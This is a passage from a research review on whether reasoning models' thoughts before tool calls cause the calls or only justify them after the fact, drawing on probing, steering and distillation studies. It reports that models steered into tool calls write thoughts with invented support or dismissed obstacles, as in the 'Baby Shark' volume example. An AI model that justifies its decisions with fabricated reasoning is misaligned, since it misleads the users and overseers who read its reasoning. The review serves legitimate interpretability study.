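Tool calls probably include both kinds. Copying "Oslo" from the request is like finding a fact in a passage, and a student might do it just as well after an irrelevant thought. Working out Friday's date is more like the maths problems. Swapping ToolGT's thoughts between requests would show how much of its gain depends on their content, and for which calls.

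### Putting the thought after the answer

Wadhwa and colleagues, like ToolGT, used thoughts that explained answers already known. These thoughts raised accuracy by 5 points when placed before the answer and by 8 points when placed after it. Shuffling the words in the thoughts did serious harm only when they came before the answer, where the student has to produce the jumbled words first.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the reverse of ToolGT. It trains a student on thoughts that a model wrote before answering, but puts the answer in the student's prompt. The student learns to write reasoning for a conclusion it has been given, even though the text of the thoughts is unchanged. Whether a thought is an explanation written after the fact therefore depends on whether the student already has the answer when it writes the thought.

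ToolGT could easily be rearranged like Wadhwa and colleagues' data, with each call before its thought. The student could then stop after the call, so it would generate no extra tokens when used. If it still rejected unsuitable tools as well as the thought-first student, the gain in Llama and Mistral-7B would come from training on the thoughts rather than from writing them before each call. The values in the calls would be a harder test, since the student would have to produce the date 2026-03-06 before writing out which date "Friday" meant.

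## Whether the call is settled before the thought

Before a reasoning model writes the first word of its thought, researchers can often predict from its internal activations whether it will call a tool. This gives the gloss view some support, but only for the decision to call. In the test that comes closest to covering the rest of the call, researchers could usually predict a large model's choice of tool at the start, but often couldn't predict its exact arguments until it had nearly finished thinking.

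### How a probe predicts a decision

Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each token on the way to choosing the next one. To build a linear probe, researchers run the model on many requests and record whether it calls a tool each time. They also save the activations h from one layer at the last token before the thought. They then fit a list of weights w in the formula

p(call) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)),

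so that requests that led to a call score near 1 and the others score near 0. Finally, they test the probe on new requests. The model itself doesn't change.

AUROC, the usual measure of a probe, is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request that led to a call than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

Esakkiraja and colleagues probed two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. One of their tests, When2Call, has 3,652 multiple-choice items. A tool call is the right response to about 57% of them. For the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. The other test combines two parts of BFCL, one with simple requests that a tool can handle and one with requests that no available tool fits.

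Before the first word of the thought, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both tests, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. It dropped about 5% of the way into the thought, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's early prediction agreed with its final one more than 80% of the time, and the final one almost always matched what the model did. When the two predictions differed, either the early one was wrong or the model's choice changed during the thought.

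### Steering the decision

A probe shows that activations predict a decision, but not that they cause it. To test for a cause, Esakkiraja and colleagues used activation steering. They averaged the activations before the thought for requests that led to a call, did the same for requests that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean(h | call) − mean(h | no call).

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations pushes it towards calling a tool, and subtracting it pushes the model away. The experiment used 100 requests for each model, test and direction. The table shows how often the decision flipped at the strongest setting. GLM has no mode without thoughts.

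| Model | Test | Thoughts | Call removed | Call added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | on | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | on | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | on | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | on | 58% | 79% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 7% to 79% for the share of decisions that steering flipped, though the lowest rate at full strength with thoughts on is 11%. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to tool calls.

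The thoughts often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play music. With steering, it notes the same problem but justifies calling the tool anyway, and sets the volume to 100.

Two other language models compared the steered responses with the originals. They agreed on how to classify 161 of the responses in which steering had added a call, and 156 of these either contained invented support for the call or dismissed an obstacle that the thought had acknowledged. Of 88 responses in which steering had removed a call, only 4 contained invented support, and in 61 the thought hedged much more than the original or wavered between the options.

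So a model can write a plausible justification for a decision that researchers steered it into. This doesn't show that its ordinary thoughts work the same way, because the steering often forced tool calls that the request didn't justify.

The steering also continued while the model wrote its thought, so it may have changed the thought, which then changed the call. The comparison with thoughts off is some evidence that it did. In three of the four comparisons for Qwen3-4B, steering flipped far more decisions with thoughts on than with them off, by about four to five standard errors. If the thought only described a decision already made, turning it off shouldn't make the decision so much harder to flip. But a model that writes a thought also generates many more tokens while being steered, which could explain the difference even if the content of the thought doesn't matter.

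### Needing a tool and deciding to use one

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that needing a tool is different from deciding to use one. They had six models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, attempt tasks without tools. The tasks included arithmetic, factual questions and tracing what a program does. If a model failed a task, they labelled the task as one it needed a tool for. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the model's activations at the last token of the request.

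Trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar probe that predicts whether the next step requires a tool, and a second that predicts how risky the call is. Neither probe predicts the call's arguments.

The models often didn't act on the signal that Sun and colleagues found. The smallest one made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, though models can solve most of those tasks without a tool. The information a probe finds in a model therefore doesn't always determine what the model does.

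Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose one of two opening sentences for the model's response. In one, the model states that it can manage without a tool, and in the other, that it needs one. The model then continued the response and could still do the opposite. On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The two Llama models only partly followed the sentence, but it had a large effect on the Qwen models. The text itself changed what the models did, even though either sentence could pass for a gloss in a training dataset.

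A thought can also replace a call. When Sun and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason first about whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model described the call it was going to make but didn't produce a valid one.

### What else a probe can pick up

A probe might predict the decision by detecting features of the request, even if the model hasn't decided yet. For example, a model usually won't make a call if no available tool fits the request, so a probe that detects the mismatch will predict the decision well. Researchers can check for this by training a simple classifier on the words of the request and comparing its AUROC with the probe's.

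Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, probed a related decision. Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before the thought, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the text. It stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three quarters of the thought and rose to 0.976 only at the end. The main test used short reconstructed conversations. On complete ones, the probe before the thought did somewhat better than the text classifier, but still much worse than the probe at the end.

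This looks like the opposite of what Esakkiraja and colleagues found. The difference may come partly from the tasks, since whether to join a conversation may be harder to judge immediately than whether a tool fits a request. It may also come partly from the controls. Mendi and Bent found that the early signal looked stronger when they mixed conversations from different sources, because a probe can learn to tell the sources apart. The BFCL test has the same weakness, since its requests with a suitable tool and those without one come from separate collections. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline, so it is hard to tell how much their early signal adds to what the request text already shows.

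Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the thought affected the decision. Cutting the thought off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The first result alone is therefore weak evidence that content matters, because much of the effect came from disrupting the format the model was used to. However, decisions changed 12.6 points less often with the first half of the original thought than with filler, and they conclude that the content has a modest but real influence.

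The probe may instead detect the word the model is about to write. Suppose a thought runs "search_hotels won't help, so I'll use search_flights". Just before the first function name, the activations must contain what the model needs to write "search_hotels", even though it will end up calling search_flights.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. They applied a small probe just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, in cases where it hadn't yet named the right one. The probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. As the model wrote its conclusion, the probe identified the final answer 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before it appeared and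 85.7% of the time one token before.

This makes high scores at the end of a thought weak evidence about when the model decided, because the call comes next. It is less of a problem for probes before the thought, where the next words are usually something like "The user is asking" whether or not a call follows.

The pattern also isn't universal. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, with a different probe and at more positions, and the probe predicted the final answer better than it predicted the next option the model would mention. Even before the thought had mentioned any option, the probe predicted the final answer about 40 points better than a baseline that always picked the most common letter. They couldn't identify which of the differences between the two experiments reversed the result, and they didn't test tool calls.

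### Tool names and arguments

None of these probes predicts arguments, and a probe for them would be hard to build, because a date or a search query has far more possible values than a yes-or-no decision. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, used a simpler method. They wanted to speed up agents by starting a tool before the model finished thinking, so they made a copy of the model write its call after only the first token of its response. They compared this early call with the one the model made after its full thought.

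Qwen3-32B's early call had the same tool name as its final one in 74.6% to 99.6% of cases across five tests. The rate was highest on HotpotQA, where the tool is a Wikipedia search and the model had little choice. BFCL offers more choice, and the names still matched in 99.2% of cases. The small models that Qi tested on BFCL often chose the wrong function without a short thought, so a large model may choose the function earlier than a small one.

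The exact arguments matched in 7.6% to 83.9% of cases. In a separate run, they matched in 79% of cases on tau2-bench, 30% on HotpotQA and 11% on GAIA. The tools in tau2-bench query databases such as an airline's, while GAIA's research questions require web searches. The rates probably differ because database queries often take values already in the conversation, whereas the model has to think up a good search query.

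Bai and colleagues repeated the test on GAIA, letting the copy read more of the thought each time before it had to make the call.

| Share of the thought available | Exact arguments matched |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| 80% | 61.0% |
| All | 97.5% |

The model and the request were the same in every row, so either the text of the thought or the extra computation that came with it changed the arguments. In most of these cases, the model would have sent a different search if it hadn't been allowed to think.

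The test doesn't show that the later search was better. It also counts any change of wording as a mismatch, even between "population of Oslo 2020" and "Oslo population 2020", which would find the same pages. Early calls that didn't match still typically shared their first 18 tokens with the final call, although some of those tokens would be the tool's name and fixed punctuation.

Bai and colleagues had the model always write its most likely next token, so the calls they compared contain no randomness. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, allowed randomness. They took failed attempts by models that work with images and text, kept the first thought of each attempt fixed, and had the model write the next call 16 times. The tools were a Python interpreter, a web search and an image zoom. A language model sorted the calls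 by purpose.

The 16 calls fell into 2.9 to 3.4 kinds on average, depending on the tool, and about 30% of the thoughts led to only one kind. So in most of these cases, neither the request nor the thought fully determined the call. If the model had settled the call before thinking, it should have made the same kind of call every time.

An average of three kinds could still mean that 14 calls were alike and the other two were each different. The thoughts also came from failed attempts, where the model may have been less sure what to do. Because Kang and colleagues kept each thought fixed, they didn't measure how much the calls would change with a different thought. To measure that, they could sample several thoughts for one request and compare the variety of calls across thoughts with the variety after a single thought.

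### From an early signal to "thoughts are glosses"

Esakkiraja and colleagues limit their claim to whether a model calls a tool. The broader argument needs five premises to show that thoughts in tool-calling data only comment on a decision already made and that developers can delete them without loss.

1. **Before the thought, a probe can predict whether the model will call a tool.** This is true of the two models that Esakkiraja and colleagues tested, though the request alone may account for part of the result.

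2. **If a probe can predict the decision, the model has already made it.** This is where the argument first fails. The activations before the thought depend only on the request and the model, so anything that follows from the request might be predictable from them. Take a student that always works out Friday's date correctly in its thought. Its call is perfectly predictable in advance, yet without the thought it might get the date wrong. A linear probe is too simple to do the date calculation itself, but it can detect simpler features of the request, such as the lack of a suitable tool.

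3. **The early decision leads to the call without going through the thought.** The steering experiment leaves this open, because the steering also affected the thought. A better test would steer the model only before the thought, replace the steered thought with one from an unsteered run, and see whether the call still flips. If it does, the decision can reach the call without the steered thought.

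4. **If the model has settled whether to call a tool, it has also settled which tool and which arguments.** For a large model, this is often true of the tool. It is false for many arguments, as the GAIA results show.

5. **A thought that doesn't affect a trained model's call can't help a student learn.** This doesn't follow, because the student may not yet be able to do what the trained model does silently. Even thoughts written after the call was known can contain steps that lead a student to the right call.

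The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, for some requests, a reasoning model is already strongly inclined to call a tool, or not to, before it writes anything. Part of the thought that follows may only justify that inclination.

### What to expect when the thoughts are removed

Removing the thoughts should do little harm to a call that the model settles before writing them, but it should make the arguments worse if the model works them out in the thoughts. The small loss on single calls is consistent with this, since many BFCL requests state the values that the call needs.

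The ToolGT results seem to contradict the idea that the call is settled before the thought. Thoughts made little difference to the calls on average but greatly improved two students' decisions about whether to call a tool, which probes can predict early. One explanation is that a model can decide early but wrongly. The models that Sun and colleagues tested made unnecessary calls even though their activations indicated that they didn't need a tool. Training on calls without thoughts could strengthen that habit, while a thought gives the student a chance to change the decision.

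Removing the thoughts can also change when a student decides. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on only the decision to speak or stay silent. A probe could predict the fine-tuned model's decision from the activations at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.664 for the original model before its thought. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the fine-tuned model writes its decision as the next token. But the fine-tuned model also made better decisions than the original did with thoughts, scoring 0.620 against 0.536 on a measure that weights speaking and silence equally. When the fine-tuned model had to think first, its score fell to 0.367.

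Of the studies found in a literature search, this one comes closest to probing students trained with and without thoughts. But the model that wrote thoughts hadn't been trained on a teacher's thoughts, and neither model called tools. The search may have missed a study that probes matched tool-calling students.

Suitable students exist. In *From State to Action*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on the same multi-turn tool-use dialogues in several formats. One format had only the calls, and another had a free-form thought before each action. In a third, the model first wrote structured notes on the user's goal, the values collected so far, whether it had enough information to act, and the planned calls. The table shows the percentage of successes. A call counts as a success only if it uses the right tool with exactly the right arguments. The calls-only scores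 for the four larger models are calculated from the gains the paper reports.

| Model size | Bare calls | Free-form thoughts | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 78.24 | 65.43 | 83.90 |
| 1.7B | 78.67 | 73.18 | 84.16 |
| 4B | 80.31 | 79.62 | 86.10 |
| 8B | 83.58 | 81.35 | 88.45 |
| 14B | 90.42 | 84.77 | 94.10 |

Free-form thoughts did worse than bare calls at every size, and structured notes did better. That improvement fits the content view, since the notes record values that later calls need. But a separate program also checked the notes and could prompt the model to try again, which may explain part of the gain.

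Free-form thoughts hurt the smallest model by making it worse at choosing the tool. It named the right tool 71.6% of the time with thoughts and 88.4% without. If the tool and success scores cover the same turns, then among calls with the right tool, the arguments were right about 91% of the time with thoughts and about 89% without. That small difference means little, because the two groups contain different calls. Still, the scores suggest that a thought can disrupt a choice of tool that the model would otherwise have made correctly, without making the arguments any worse.

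Guo and colleagues could use the method from *SPORK* on these students without building any probes. They would force the student trained on free-form thoughts to make each call immediately, then compare it with the call the same student makes after thinking. The bare-call student should usually be right where the early call is already right and doesn't change. It should make more mistakes where only the later call is right, especially in values that the request doesn't state. They should separately count calls that are wrong both times, because the thought may have repeated an early mistake.
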